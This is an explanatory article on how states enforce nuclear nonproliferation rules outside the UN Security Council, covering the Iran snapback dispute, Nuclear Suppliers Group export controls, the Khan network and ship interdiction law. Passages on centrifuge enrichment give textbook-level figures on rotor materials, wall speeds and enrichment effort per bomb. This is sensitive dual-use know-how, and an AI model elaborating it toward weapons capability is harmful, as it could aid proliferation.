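# Nonproliferation enforcement outside the Security Council

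## Why states enforce nuclear rules without the Security Council

Nuclear nonproliferation enforcement is what governments do when another state breaks, or seems about to break, the rules against acquiring nuclear weapons. The UN Charter gives the main responsibility to the Security Council, a body of 15 states whose decisions bind every UN member. Each of its five permanent members (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) can veto a decision. When the Council cannot agree, governments that still want the rules enforced act without it. They stop shipments, freeze money, cut off banks and oil sales, and refuse to sell equipment, and they have occasionally sabotaged machinery. Since 2022 the United States has applied several of these methods to advanced AI chips.

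### The treaty, the inspectors and the Council

The central rules are in the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in force since 1970. It recognises five nuclear-weapon states, the same five that hold vetoes in the Security Council. Under the bargain described in Mutalov's *UN Security Council’s Waning Role in Addressing Nuclear Nonproliferation* (2025), every other member agrees not to make, acquire or possess nuclear weapons, and to accept inspection of all its peaceful nuclear work. In return, the five promise not to hand weapons to anyone, to share civilian nuclear technology, and to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined, and the treaty sets no penalty for members that break it.

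Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in Vienna check the nuclear material that a state declares and look for signs of undeclared material. The agency calls these checks safeguards. *Exposing Nuclear Non-compliance* describes how a discovery reaches the Security Council. Inspectors report a breach to the director general, who passes the report to the agency's 35-state Board of Governors. The board can then make a formal finding of non-compliance, call on the state to correct it, and report it to the Security Council and the UN General Assembly. The agency itself can do little to penalize a state beyond withdrawing technical help.

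A finding of non-compliance is therefore a vote by governments, and governments sometimes hold back. By early 1993, inspectors had found gaps in North Korea's declaration of its nuclear material, and North Korea had refused a special inspection. Mutalov writes that the board deliberately left the word "non-compliance" out of its resolution that February because it would have triggered the duty to report. North Korea announced its withdrawal from the treaty anyway. The board made the finding in April, and in May the Council adopted a resolution that "called upon" North Korea to reconsider.

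Article 25 of the Charter commits UN members to carry out the Council's "decisions". Some states read this to cover every resolution, while others, including the United States, hold that only a paragraph beginning "decides", or an equivalent, creates a legal duty. Lawyers ordinarily treat "urges" and "calls upon" as requests, so the 1993 resolution, which used those terms, bound nobody. Sanctions need the stronger wording, and the resolution must get nine votes and no veto. During the Cold War the Council imposed sanctions on only one would-be nuclear state, apartheid South Africa. After 1990 it acted against Iraq, North Korea and Iran.

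### Uranium enrichment

Most of the disputes in these cases concern uranium. Only about 0.7% of the atoms in natural uranium are uranium-235, the form that sustains a chain reaction; nearly all the rest are the slightly heavier uranium-238. Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235 to between 3% and 5% for most power reactors and to about 90% for weapons. The usual machine is the gas centrifuge, a thin upright cylinder that spins a gaseous uranium compound at very high speed. The heavier molecules move towards the wall, leaving the gas near the centre a little richer in uranium-235. Each centrifuge enriches the gas only slightly, so engineers link hundreds or thousands into "cascades", in which each stage feeds the next. The rotors need very strong steel, aluminium or carbon fibre, and the motors need electrical converters that hold them at an exact speed. Many such parts are dual-use goods,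 which have both civilian and weapons uses. The cascades are dual-use too, and most of the effort goes into the early stages of enrichment. Of 1,000 atoms of natural uranium, about 7 are uranium-235. Removing 825 of the others enriches the uranium to 4%, removing another 163 brings it to about 60%, and removing only about 4 more brings it to 90%.

### The deadlock over Iran

Iran ratified the NPT in 1970. The IAEA board first reported Iran to the Council in 2006, for failing to cooperate with an investigation into undeclared activities. The Council ordered Iran to halt certain nuclear work and imposed sanctions in a series of resolutions when it did not. Resolution 1737 of December 2006 created a committee of Council members to oversee the sanctions, and a later resolution added a panel of independent experts to track violations. In 2015 Iran accepted limits on its programme in a deal with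 the five permanent members, Germany and the European Union. The Council endorsed the deal in Resolution 2231 and lifted the sanctions.

The negotiators wrote a way around the veto, known as snapback, into that resolution. Normally, a state that wants sanctions must win a vote to impose them. Under snapback, any party to the deal could notify the Council of a significant breach (UN News, 2025). The Council then had 30 days to vote on a text continuing the sanctions relief. Unless that text passed, the old sanctions returned automatically, so a permanent member could restore them by vetoing the text but could not veto their return.

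France, Germany and the United Kingdom started the procedure to restore UN sanctions on Iran in August 2025. On 19 September, only Algeria, China, Pakistan and Russia voted to continue sanctions relief, while nine states voted against and two abstained, according to the UN's meeting record, *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution that Would Continue Iran Sanctions Relief*. The resolution had too few votes to pass even without a veto. A week later, China and Russia tried to extend the relief by six months and also failed. The sanctions returned on 27 September.

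The UN sanctions on Iran returned without working machinery to enforce them. Snapback had removed the need for consent to restore the sanctions, but the Council's committees decide by consensus, so consent was needed again to carry them out. The UN Secretariat proposed eight people for the expert panel, and the sanctions committee never approved them. In its first nine months, according to *Iran* (2026), a briefing by the research group Security Council Report, the committee held no meetings, let through 13 requests for exemptions from the asset freeze, and did not approve an American proposal to update the list of sanctioned names. China and Russia answered each exemption request with a letter stating that they did not recognise the committee. The dispute also spread to other Council business. By August 2026, the Council had still not agreed who would lead its committees that year, according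 to Massoud's *Iran sanctions dispute paralyses UN Security Council in record eight-month deadlock* (2026).

The IAEA's route to the Council met the same obstacle. Its board found Iran in non-compliance on 12 June 2025, shortly before Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites. Iran then suspended cooperation, and inspectors have not seen the bombed sites since. On 9 September 2026 the board voted 23 to 3, with eight abstentions, to report Iran to the Council for the first time in 20 years. China, Niger and Russia voted against. ABC News' *UN nuclear watchdog board reports Iran to the UN Security Council* (2026) gives the agency's last figure for Iran's most sensitive stock as 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched up to 60%. Rafael Grossi, the agency's director general, has said that this could be enough for as many as ten bombs if Iran chose to build them. Iran says its programme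 is peaceful. Its foreign ministry spokesman blamed the loss of access on the American and Israeli attacks, Xinhua reported in *Iran slams IAEA board resolution referring nuclear issue to UN Security Council* (2026). Iran's ambassador to the agency told the board that safe access to the sites was "materially impossible", according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026).

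Eight days after the referral, the Council voted on an American text to extend the expert panel's mandate for a year. Eleven states voted in favour and Pakistan and Somalia abstained, but China and Russia vetoed the text, and the panel lapsed before any members were appointed. After a Russian veto ended the equivalent panel on North Korea in 2024, some states built a replacement outside the UN. The same idea surfaced for Iran within hours of the vote. Associated Press' *Russia and China veto US proposal for UN experts* (2026) mentions a possible monitoring team of France, Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States. Massoud's *US pushes for new UN multilateral body to monitor Iran sanctions* (2026) reports that by 1 October Washington was seeking a new multilateral body to monitor the sanctions.

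States disagree about whether the UN sanctions on Iran still exist. China and Russia say the three European states had no standing to use snapback and did not follow the proper procedure; Russia called the three "chronic violators" of the deal themselves. On this view the snapback was void, so Resolution 2231 expired on schedule on 18 October 2025, ending the sanctions for good and taking Iran's nuclear programme off the Council's agenda. The Europeans and the United States answer that the resolution required only a notification from a party that believed there had been a significant breach, and that the Europeans gave one. On their view the sanctions bind every UN member, and the September veto affected only the panel, since the committee has no fixed term, as The Citizen pointed out in *UN faces contentious Iran nuclear vote ahead of General Assembly*. The UN Secretariat also treats the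 sanctions as back in force and has put the sanctions list back on its website, according to the UN's record of a June 2026 meeting, *Security Council Warned Iran Nuclear Stalemate Is Creating Oversight Vacuum*.

The Western reading fits the resolution's wording better, since the text did not make the trigger depend on other states' agreement. But this has settled little in practice, because China and Russia, two of the states best placed to sell Iran what the sanctions forbid, have both written that they do not consider themselves bound. Any substantive resolution to settle the point would need the consent of both sides.

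### Acting with a resolution, beyond one, or without one

Governments have different legal grounds for putting pressure on Iran. The most secure is carrying out a Council resolution. A UN asset freeze, for example, reaches a bank account only when a state orders its own banks to comply. When UN sanctions returned in September 2025, the European Union quickly issued the regulations its member states needed (Iran Watch, 2025).

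A state or the European Union can also impose autonomous sanctions, which it adopts on its own authority and which go beyond what the Council requires. These are often designations, in which the government puts a named person, company or ship on its sanctions list, usually freezing their assets and barring dealings with them. On the day of the September veto, the Associated Press reported, the US government designated two companies and three individuals that it accused of helping Iran move money through digital currencies. China and Russia, which could block changes to the UN list, had no say over the American one.

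Other measures, including secondary sanctions, sabotage and agreements among exporters not to sell, have no basis in any Council resolution. Secondary sanctions penalise foreign firms for dealing with a sanctioned country, even where the deal has no link to the state imposing them. A Chinese refinery that buys oil from an Iranian seller and pays in yuan breaks no American law in the ordinary sense, yet the United States can still shut it out of American markets and banks. Washington revived such penalties when it left the nuclear deal in 2018, although the Council's own sanctions had already been lifted.

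The states concerned negotiate over these boundaries. In 2006 the Council condemned North Korea's missile tests and urged states to take care in their trade with the country. China and Russia insisted on leaving out any reference to Chapter VII, the part of the Charter that covers sanctions and force. Mutalov writes that they feared the United States would use it as a basis for its own enforcement. The dispute over snapback also affects where the boundaries lie. France may regard a European freeze on an Iranian company's assets as carrying out a binding decision, while Russia may regard the same freeze as having no UN basis.

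### Denial, delay and coercion

Governments impose sanctions for several reasons at once. According to Mutalov, the first UN sanctions on North Korea were meant to reverse its policies, limit what it could build, show support for the rules and help the talks then under way. A sanction shows support for the rules as soon as a government announces it, whatever the target does next. Three other results are harder to achieve: denial, where the target cannot get an item; delay, where it gets the item later than it otherwise would have; and coercion, where it changes its policy. A measure can achieve one of these without the others. For example, a country may still build a bomb, but ten years later than planned.

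Each test compares what happened with what would have happened without the measure. Nobody can observe what would have happened, which is a bigger problem for some tests than for others.

A refused sale is easy to document, but the effect of denial is harder to establish because the buyer may have found another supplier, made the part at home or never needed it much. For example, an Israeli strike in October 2024 destroyed several of Iran's planetary mixers, the large machines that blend solid missile fuel. Iran Watch noted that a year later Iran did not appear to have replaced them, although Chinese firms sell such mixers. The apparent lack of replacements could reflect export controls, caution in Beijing or purchases that outsiders have not noticed. How effective export controls were depends on which explanation is correct.

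Measuring how long a weapons programme was delayed requires knowing how fast it would have advanced without interference. States keep their timetables secret, and projects also fall behind because of internal problems such as bad engineering or changes of leadership. A state may also switch to another route to a weapon. Under a 1994 agreement with the United States, North Korea froze its plutonium plant at Yongbyon, and the IAEA monitored the freeze until the early 2000s. Most observers accept that this closed the plutonium route for those years, but in the late 1990s North Korea began a secret uranium enrichment programme. Estimating how much time the freeze gained would require knowing whether North Korea would have started that programme anyway, and how fast its plutonium production would have grown.

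Coercion is the hardest to establish, because it depends on why leaders made a decision. South Africa built six nuclear devices under a UN arms embargo, then dismantled them around the time apartheid ended. The embargo may have contributed, as may the end of the Cold War or the outgoing government's reluctance to leave a bomb to its successors. Governments also disagree about why Iran stopped honouring the nuclear deal. In the September 2025 Security Council debate, France said that Iran had chosen to do so since 2019, while China said that American withdrawal and "maximum pressure" had left Iran no choice. Both claims depend on what Iran would have done if the United States had stayed in the deal.

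A more basic problem with Iran is that since June 2025 the IAEA has been unable to verify how much enriched uranium the country holds, in what form, or where.

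## The Nuclear Suppliers Group: refusing to sell

The oldest way of enforcing the nuclear rules without the Security Council is supply denial, in which producers agree not to sell a sensitive item to certain buyers. The main such arrangement is the Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose 48 member governments have agreed on what they will export and on what conditions. The group is not based on a treaty, and each government applies the rules through its own export laws.

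### India, Iraq and the two lists

Article III.2 of the NPT forbids members to supply nuclear material, or equipment "especially designed or prepared" for making or processing it, to a non-nuclear-weapon state unless IAEA safeguards cover the material. The treaty does not define the quoted phrase, so fifteen exporting states met in Vienna between 1971 and 1974, under the Swiss professor Claude Zangger, to agree on what it meant. They drew up a "trigger list", so called because exporting anything on it triggers a demand for safeguards, according to the committee history in the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Export Controls* (2026). This group, the Zangger Committee, still meets, but it deals only with goods that Article III.2 covers.

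In May 1974 India exploded a nuclear device made with plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use. India had never joined the treaty. France, a major exporter, had not yet joined either, so a committee tied to the treaty could not cover every major supplier. In 1975 seven exporting states began meeting in London: the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France, West Germany, Canada and Japan. They and the governments that joined them published guidelines and a trigger list of their own in 1978. The group was then inactive until 1991, according to its own history, reissued as the IAEA's *Communication Received from the Permanent Mission of the Argentine Republic* (2026).

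The discovery of Iraq's weapons programme after the 1991 Gulf War revived the group, according to a 2002 review by GAO, the audit agency of the US Congress. Iraq, a member of the NPT, had bought industrial goods that no nuclear list covered and used them to build equipment on the trigger list. At a 1992 meeting in Warsaw, the suppliers added a second list for dual-use goods, with some 65 items according to VERTIC's *Export control over nuclear and other radioactive material*. They also agreed to tell one another about dual-use sales they had refused.

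The Warsaw meeting also tightened the condition for trigger-list goods. Previously, safeguards had to cover only the plant that used the imported item, so a buyer could run a second plant that no inspector saw. Since 1992, a non-nuclear-weapon state has had to accept safeguards on all its nuclear facilities before members will sell it anything on the trigger list. The Nuclear Suppliers Group's *Guidelines for Nuclear Transfers* (2023) allow an exception for supplies that an existing plant needs to operate safely. They also exempt contracts that a supplier signed before April 1992 or, if it joined the group later, before it joined. The terms for enrichment plants are stricter. The buyer must belong to the NPT and comply fully with it, and where possible the seller should provide a working plant in a form the buyer cannot copy.

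### One order of steel

Maraging steel, a very strong alloy, shows how the dual-use rules work. The stress in the wall of a thin spinning tube equals the material's density multiplied by the square of the wall's speed, so the tube's top speed is the square root of its strength-to-density ratio. An aluminium alloy that just meets the group's strength threshold of 460 megapascals would burst at a little over 400 metres per second. Maraging steel at its threshold of 1,950 megapascals could reach nearly 500, and carbon fibre can go faster still. A centrifuge's theoretical maximum output rises with the fourth power of its wall speed. Switching from that aluminium to that steel therefore roughly doubles the maximum, although real machines gain less.

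Suppose a trading company in a Gulf port orders steel bars from a European mill. Under the Nuclear Suppliers Group's *Guidelines for Transfers of Nuclear-Related Dual-Use Equipment, Materials, Software, and Related Technology* (2023), the mill needs an export licence if the steel can reach a tensile strength of 1,950 megapascals at 20 °C, even if only after heat treatment. The exemption for pieces measuring 75 millimetres or less in every direction does not cover long bars.

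The mill applies to its own government, since the group never votes on a sale. Officials should obtain a statement from the final user of what the steel is for and where it will go, and an assurance that nobody will use it for nuclear explosives or in nuclear plants outside safeguards. They then consider whether the steel suits the stated purpose, whether that purpose suits the buyer, and whether the buyer has a record of secret purchasing. They also consider the receiving country's treaty membership, its safeguards and the quality of its export controls. They have good reason to refuse if a trader cannot name a plausible factory.

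After refusing, the government notifies the other members. If the trader then tries a mill in a second member state, that state's officials should consult the first government before approving a similar sale. This "no undercut" rule stops buyers from shopping around unnoticed. It requires consultation but not consent, so the second government can still approve the sale.

The trader might next order steel slightly too weak for the list. To cover such cases, the group adopted a catch-all control in 2004, which requires a licence for an unlisted item that is or may be meant for a nuclear explosive programme. Members write the rule into national law in different ways. The Czech version, printed in the Official Journal of the European Union (2026), applies even if the exporter only has "grounds for suspecting" a forbidden use. The group's minimum catch-all rule is narrower than its rule for listed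 goods, under which governments should also refuse sales to fuel plants outside safeguards. A catch-all control also depends on somebody at the steel mill becoming suspicious.

### Rules without a referee

Outsiders cannot easily tell how well members follow these rules. In 2002 GAO examined the Nuclear Suppliers Group and three similar groups covering missiles, chemical and biological weapons, and conventional arms. Between 45% and 65% of each group's members had never reported a refusal, and three countries had sent 66% of all 951 notices of refusal. Some members may have received few suspicious applications. But officials also described "informal denials", in which Australia, France, Japan and others discouraged exporters from applying for licences they were unlikely to get. An informal denial stops a sale without producing a notice, so the next supplier the buyer approaches has no warning.

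Members of the Nuclear Suppliers Group did not report the sales they approved, which made it hard to know whether one had sold something another had refused to sell. The United States proposed in May 2002 that members start reporting approvals. Other members worried about commercial secrets, and one State Department official told auditors that the members were "self-policing". The 2023 dual-use guidelines still do not require members to report approvals.

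The group also has no penalty for a member that breaks the rules. GAO called Russia's export of nuclear fuel to India a clear violation of Russia's commitments, but the other members had no means of enforcing those commitments. Changing the guidelines takes unanimous consent, so any member can block a reform aimed at itself. The group has no secretariat to investigate complaints; Japan's mission in Vienna keeps the records and passes on documents.

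The guidelines are stricter about buyers. If the IAEA board finds a state in non-compliance, the group's members are supposed to hold an extraordinary meeting within a month and decide on a response. The board made such a finding against Iran in June 2025. The group's history, revised in April 2026, mentions no meeting in response, but the group keeps its discussions confidential and may have met without announcing it.

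### The Khan network

The most damaging failure of supply denial involved the network of Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, which made much of its merchandise outside the group's reach. In the 1970s Khan worked for a Dutch contractor to Urenco, the European enrichment company, and took centrifuge designs back to Pakistan. He used them to build the country's enrichment programme, buying parts from European firms. From the late 1980s his network also sold designs and equipment to Iran, Libya and North Korea.

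A front company in Dubai ordered centrifuge components for Libya from a factory in Malaysia. Neither Malaysia nor the United Arab Emirates belonged to the Nuclear Suppliers Group, so no member government had to license the finished parts. The factory "apparently had to buy a great deal of equipment" for the job, according to the Carnegie Endowment's *Strengthening Enforcement*. A member government might have caught some of those purchases, but machine tools have many innocent uses. The Malaysian firm said it made only certain components and did not know their purpose.

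Intelligence agencies exposed Khan's trade, and in 2003 the United States and its partners stopped a ship carrying parts to Libya. In 2004 the group adopted its catch-all control, and the Security Council passed Resolution 1540, which requires every state to have export controls. The resolution addressed the weakness Khan had exploited, which was that the group's rules bind only its members. But export controls in places such as Dubai and Kuala Lumpur still depend on officials who can recognise a centrifuge part.

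### Exceptions for India and Pakistan

The group has also made an exception to its own rules for India, which has nuclear weapons and keeps some of its plants outside safeguards. The 1992 condition therefore barred members from selling it reactors or fuel. After the United States agreed in 2005 to seek civil nuclear trade with India, it asked the group for an exemption, which the members granted in September 2008. India promised to separate its civilian plants from its military ones, place the civilian plants under safeguards, continue its halt on nuclear testing and tighten its export controls. Members may sell only to the safeguarded plants.

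Supporters could say that the bargain brought more of India's programme under inspection. But it also gave India, whose test had led to the group's creation, access to trade that NPT members had renounced nuclear weapons to obtain. Imported fuel for civilian reactors can also free India's own uranium for its military plants. Hiroshima for Global Peace's *Implementing Appropriate Export Controls on Nuclear Related Items and Technologies* reports that by 2021 India had imported uranium from several of the group's members, but there had been little other nuclear cooperation.

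India's unsafeguarded plants may also benefit from ordinary trade. Hiroshima for Global Peace cites a 2020 study by C4ADS, an American research organisation that traces illicit networks. The study examined 87 Indian companies known to have bought for more than one unsafeguarded plant, and found 124,089 imports linked to them between January 2017 and July 2019. Firms in member states supplied 92% of these imports. The figure covers everything the companies imported, so most of the goods may have been harmless, but it shows that India's nuclear contractors could buy freely in the markets the group is meant to police.

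Pakistan has no exemption, but China has sold it power reactors. China joined the group in 2004 and says the sales fall under the exemption for earlier agreements. The reactors are under safeguards, but the problem is that other Pakistani plants are not. China's earlier reactors were all at Chashma. Construction of two more began at Karachi in 2015, and Hiroshima for Global Peace questions whether an old agreement can cover reactors at a new site. The other members have had no procedure for ruling on China's claim.

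### Membership and consensus

India and Pakistan have both applied to join. The group has refused them because neither belongs to the NPT, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation. The group's published criteria list membership of the NPT or an equivalent treaty as a factor to "be considered", so members can disagree about whether it is required. China, India's main opponent, treats it as a requirement and has reportedly said that it will not accept India without Pakistan. Admission takes consensus, so China can block India alone. According to Hibbs (2017), the group's troubles began with this question, because members had kept their strategic rivalries out of export controls until the 1990s and relations with India brought those rivalries in.

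Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022 added another quarrel within the group, but Russia has not left. Grajewski (2024), in *Russia and the Global Nuclear Order*, found that Russia had reinforced its role in nuclear institutions while challenging Western interpretations of their rules. Dalton, Hibbs and colleagues (2024), in *Dimming Prospects for U.S.-Russia Nonproliferation Cooperation*, describe American and Russian cooperation over Iran and North Korea as "unraveling".

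Technical work has continued all the same. Tropepi (2026), in *Statement by Ambassador Francisco Tropepi*, told the NPT review conference in May that members had agreed changes to the control lists after each annual meeting from 2023 to 2025. These can be very narrow: the 2025 meeting adjusted the temperature range for turboexpanders, machines that cool gas by expanding it, and added helium to the entry, according to the Nuclear Suppliers Group (2026). Political agreement seems harder. The group's 2026 history still quotes a 2019 statement for the members' common position on North Korea.

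China also contests export controls from inside the group. It sponsored UN General Assembly resolutions on the peaceful use of technology that criticised such controls, and the Assembly adopted them in 2021, 2022 and 2024 with growing support (EU Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Consortium, 2025). Many developing countries share the complaint that a club of exporters decides in private who may buy technology that NPT members promised to share. The group answers that its members have refused few NPT states, and that almost all refusals concerned countries with nuclear programmes outside safeguards. Counting refusals leaves out buyers who never applied because they expected to be refused. The NPT review conference, the other forum for settling such disputes, ended in May 2026 without an agreed document for the third time running, according to WiredGov's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament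 looks even further away* (2026).

### Can refusing to sell stop a bomb?

Most people who work on export controls believe the controls slow weapons programmes. A State Department official told GAO that the four groups had caused delays, driven buyers to elaborate procurement networks and left them with older, less effective technology. Outside experts agreed that the groups had raised costs, and credited the Nuclear Suppliers Group with helping to persuade Argentina and Brazil to accept full safeguards in return for wider nuclear trade. That would count as coercion, or at least inducement, but both countries had also moved from military to civilian rule in the 1980s and begun to settle their rivalry. GAO cautioned that governments use several tools at once, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of any one.

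Spector and Murauskaite (2014), in *Countering Nuclear Commodity Smuggling*, start from the fact that practically every state seeking nuclear weapons has relied on foreign equipment, material or technology. This makes export controls look promising, but a state may import something it could make itself simply because buying it is easier.

R. Scott Kemp, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, pressed that point in *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes* (2014). Drawing on the history of national centrifuge programmes, he argues that a simple centrifuge like those built around 1960 is good enough for a small weapons programme, and that many states, including developing ones, could make it without foreign help. He concludes that supply controls cannot stop a determined state and that governments should give more attention to why states want the bomb. In a well-known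 precedent, Gernot Zippe, an Austrian engineer who had worked on centrifuges as a prisoner in the Soviet Union, rebuilt the Soviet design at the University of Virginia in the late 1950s. A centrifuge tube made of aluminium too weak to be covered by the dual-use list will still enrich uranium, but more slowly.

Two statistical studies suggest that foreign help matters nonetheless. Matthew Kroenig's *Importing the Bomb* (2009), which covers roughly the second half of the twentieth century, examined "sensitive" assistance, meaning help with weapon design, weapons-grade material, or plants for enriching uranium or extracting plutonium. States that received it were more likely to acquire nuclear weapons than states that did not, even after allowing for their wealth, industry and security threats. Matthew Fuhrmann's *Spreading Temptation* (2009) used more than 2,000 civil nuclear cooperation agreements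 signed between 1950 and 2000, and found that even peaceful help made a weapons programme more likely, especially in states facing military threats. Kroenig disputed this, arguing that the danger lay in sensitive help.

Neither study can fully separate the effect of assistance from the effect of already wanting a bomb. States that want one look harder for suppliers, and suppliers choose whom to assist. Few states have ever built nuclear weapons, so the results depend heavily on a handful of cases. The studies estimate whether assistance raises the odds of proliferation across all states, while Kemp asks whether withholding it would stop a state already determined to build a bomb. Refusing to sell could fail to stop that state and still discourage others whose leaders are less committed.

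Refusing to sell could also delay a determined state, because simple centrifuges produce so little. Enriching natural uranium to make one bomb's worth of 90% material takes around 5,000 separative work units, the standard measure of enrichment effort. Iran's basic centrifuge, the IR-1, yields about one unit a year, so Iran would need some 5,000 of them running for a year. A more advanced model with a carbon-fibre rotor yields several times as much.

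Iran's attempt to build better centrifuges is some evidence of such a delay. In the mid-1990s it obtained drawings from Khan's network for a Pakistani centrifuge with a maraging-steel rotor. An Iranian contractor later told IAEA inspectors that he had judged Iran unable to make the steel cylinders and had switched to a shorter carbon-fibre rotor. Carbon fibre of the necessary quality was also on the dual-use list. By late 2013 the agency had counted about 1,000 of the resulting IR-2m centrifuges at Iran's main enrichment plant, along with more than 15,000 IR-1s. None of the IR-2ms was enriching uranium.

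Export controls probably explain only part of that lag of nearly two decades. Iran told the agency that it had done no work on the drawings until 2002, partly for lack of staff, and a contractor's difficulty in making a part does not prove that a foreign supplier refused to sell it. On this evidence, refusing to sell may have delayed Iran's better machines by some years, but it did not stop Iran from installing thousands of carbon-fibre centrifuges after 2019.

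## The Proliferation Security Initiative: stopping shipments

On 9 December 2002 the Spanish frigate Navarra, acting on a tip from American intelligence, stopped the freighter So San in the Arabian Sea. Under sacks of cement, the boarding party found 15 short-range ballistic missiles from North Korea, with conventional warheads, and 23 containers of nitric acid for rocket engines. The cargo manifest listed neither. Spain handed the ship to the Americans, who began escorting it to their base at Diego Garcia. Yemen then protested that it had ordered the missiles and wanted them back. On 11 December the United States let the ship continue to Yemen with all its cargo.

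The White House said it had authority to stop and search the ship but "no clear authority to seize the shipment". International law did not forbid Yemen to accept missiles from North Korea. Ahlström (2005), in *The Proliferation Security Initiative*, notes that only a day earlier the White House had published a strategy that relied heavily on interdiction (stopping, searching or seizing shipments in transit). Supply denial could not have helped, because North Korea belonged to no exporters' group and was happy to sell, so the only remaining chance to stop the missiles was at sea.

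### A promise among governments

President George W. Bush announced the Proliferation Security Initiative in Krakow on 31 May 2003, saying that governments needed "the means and authority" to seize dangerous weapons and their components in transit. The United States, Australia, Japan and eight European countries drew up its rules and released a Statement of Interdiction Principles in Paris that September. Any state can join by endorsing the statement.

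Under the statement, participants undertake not to carry cargoes related to weapons of mass destruction to or from states "of proliferation concern" (Proliferation Security Initiative 2018). They also undertake to search suspect ships that fly their flag or enter their ports, and to make suspect aircraft land for inspection or refuse them passage. If another state asks to board one of their ships, they need only "seriously consider" agreeing. These commitments apply only as far as national and international law already permit. The statement names no target countries, and participants decide which states are of concern.

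The initiative has no treaty, secretariat or budget. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Proliferation Security Initiative (PSI)* (2018), an informal group of experts from 21 states plans the exercises, and nothing legally binds participants to cooperate. The initiative therefore gave governments no new power to seize cargo, and the Congressional Research Service says it is not clear that the So San case of December 2002 would have ended differently a year later. The initiative helps governments prepare by having officials from different countries practise together, learn whom to call, and review whether their own laws would let them act.

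### Who may board a ship

Suppose that, in peacetime, a freighter is carrying bars of maraging steel for centrifuge rotors from a port in South-East Asia to Iran. Its manifest lists them as construction steel. The ship's European owner has registered it under a flag of convenience, meaning the flag of a state that accepts foreign owners, in this case a small one. More than 70% of commercial ships are registered outside their owner's country. An American destroyer with good intelligence about the steel meets the freighter in the Arabian Sea.

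On the high seas, a merchant ship is under the authority of its flag state, the country that registered it. A destroyer's captain can follow a suspected freighter and question its crew by radio, but normally needs the flag state's permission to board, however good the intelligence is.

Just Security's *Five “Blockades” and One Legal Problem* lists the few exceptions that the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea allows: a warship may board a foreign merchant ship suspected of piracy, slave trading or unauthorised broadcasting, or one that has no nationality or secretly has the same nationality as the warship. Carrying weapons is not on the list. The So San's nationality was in doubt, so the Navarra could board it. Ahlström writes that the So San was on Cambodia's register, while the Congressional Research Service calls it North Korean but adds that North Korea's registry contained no ship of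 that name. If the imagined freighter flew the flag of a country whose registry had no record of it, the American captain could board to check its papers. But the right to check a ship's nationality does not include a right to keep its cargo, as the So San case showed.

Since the freighter's papers are in order, the captain has to ask the flag state for permission to board. To speed up the answer, the United States signed 11 boarding agreements between 2004 and 2010, beginning with Panama, Liberia and the Marshall Islands, which by 2018 were the three largest registries by tonnage. In the Arms Control Association's *The Proliferation Security Initiative* (2007), the maritime policy analyst Mark Valencia found that four of the first seven agreements let the Americans board and search if the flag state has not replied within two or four hours, depending on the agreement. The delay matters because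 a freighter making 14 knots covers 28 nautical miles in two hours and 56 in four, which may be enough to reach Iranian waters. The flag state can still refuse before the deadline. Permission to board also does not necessarily cover seizure, so the captain might have to ask again before taking the steel.

A 2005 protocol to the convention on unlawful acts at sea offers another way to stop a shipment if both countries have joined it. Members must make it a crime to ship weapons of mass destruction, or equipment that contributes significantly to making them. The protocol also sets out a procedure for boarding, again with the flag state's consent. For the steel, prosecutors would have to prove that the shipper intended it for a weapon, which is hard because the alloy is also used in aircraft parts and industrial tools.

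The freighter is much easier to stop if it calls at a port for fuel, because ships in port come under the port state's laws. Customs officers can open the containers, discover that the manifest is false and seize the steel, whatever the ship's flag. People who work on the initiative call this the "broken tail-light" approach, after police who pull over a car for a minor fault because they suspect something worse. The law is less clear if the freighter only passes through a country's territorial waters, which extend up to 12 nautical miles from the coast. Participants promise to search suspect ships there, but foreign ships have a right of innocent passage, and lawyers disagree about whether a suspicious cargo ends that right.

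A careful buyer can avoid most of these risks by using a ship registered in its own country or in one that will refuse consent. Ships and aircraft that a government operates for non-commercial purposes are immune from interception. The Congressional Research Service cites a Pakistani military transport plane that reportedly collected missiles in North Korea in 2002, which no participant could lawfully have intercepted.

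The Security Council could override a flag state's refusal, but it did not do so in the North Korean case. After North Korea's second nuclear test, in 2009, the Council called on flag states to allow inspections at sea and said that any state that refused must direct its ship to a port. Valencia, in *Interdiction* (2010), points out that the resolution did not authorise force against a ship that ignored both demands.

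Under the law of war at sea, a navy enforcing a valid blockade may stop ships of any flag without consent and use force against those that refuse to turn back. The United States began blockading Iranian ports on 13 April 2026, after attacking Iran with Israel in February. It ended the blockade in mid-June (Schuler, *U.S. Officially Ends Maritime Blockade of Iran*, 2026) and resumed it on 14 July (Seapower Magazine, *CENTCOM Maintains Strict Enforcement of U.S. Blockade Against Iran*, 2026). By late November the US military had redirected 158 merchant ships since July and disabled at least 15 since the spring, according to the Associated Press (*US military says it disabled another ship*, 2026). An American aircraft disabled one of them, the Palau-flagged Pacific Archer, by hitting its stern after it left Bandar Abbas. In peacetime, an American captain would have needed Palau's permission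 to board. Just Security considers the blockade of the ports well founded in the law of war, but not a later notice that claimed wartime boarding rights over any ship under US Treasury sanctions, anywhere outside neutral waters. Finucane and Ingber argue that American attacks on neutral ships violate the UN Charter (*Blockade and Article 2(4) of the UN Charter*, 2026).

### The BBC China

The seizure that officials most often cite as the initiative's success took place in port. In October 2003 the German-owned BBC China was carrying centrifuge parts, made in Malaysia for the Khan network, from Dubai towards Libya. According to the Congressional Research Service, the United States reportedly asked the owner to send the ship to Taranto, in southern Italy, after it left the Suez Canal. Officials there searched it and removed the parts. Because the owner cooperated, nobody had to chase the ship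 or ask its flag state for permission to board it at sea.

Two former American officials, Robert Joseph and Brendan Melley, implied in 2008 that the initiative deserved credit for the diversion. Boese reports in *Interdiction Initiative Successes Assessed* that John Wolf, who was assistant secretary of state for nonproliferation at the time of the operation, and foreign officials familiar with it said it grew out of work that began before the initiative existed. Wolf's account seems more reliable, since his own office would have shared in any credit given to the initiative. Germany and Italy were founding participants, so their new contacts may have sped up the diversion, but that would be a smaller achievement than the one officials claimed.

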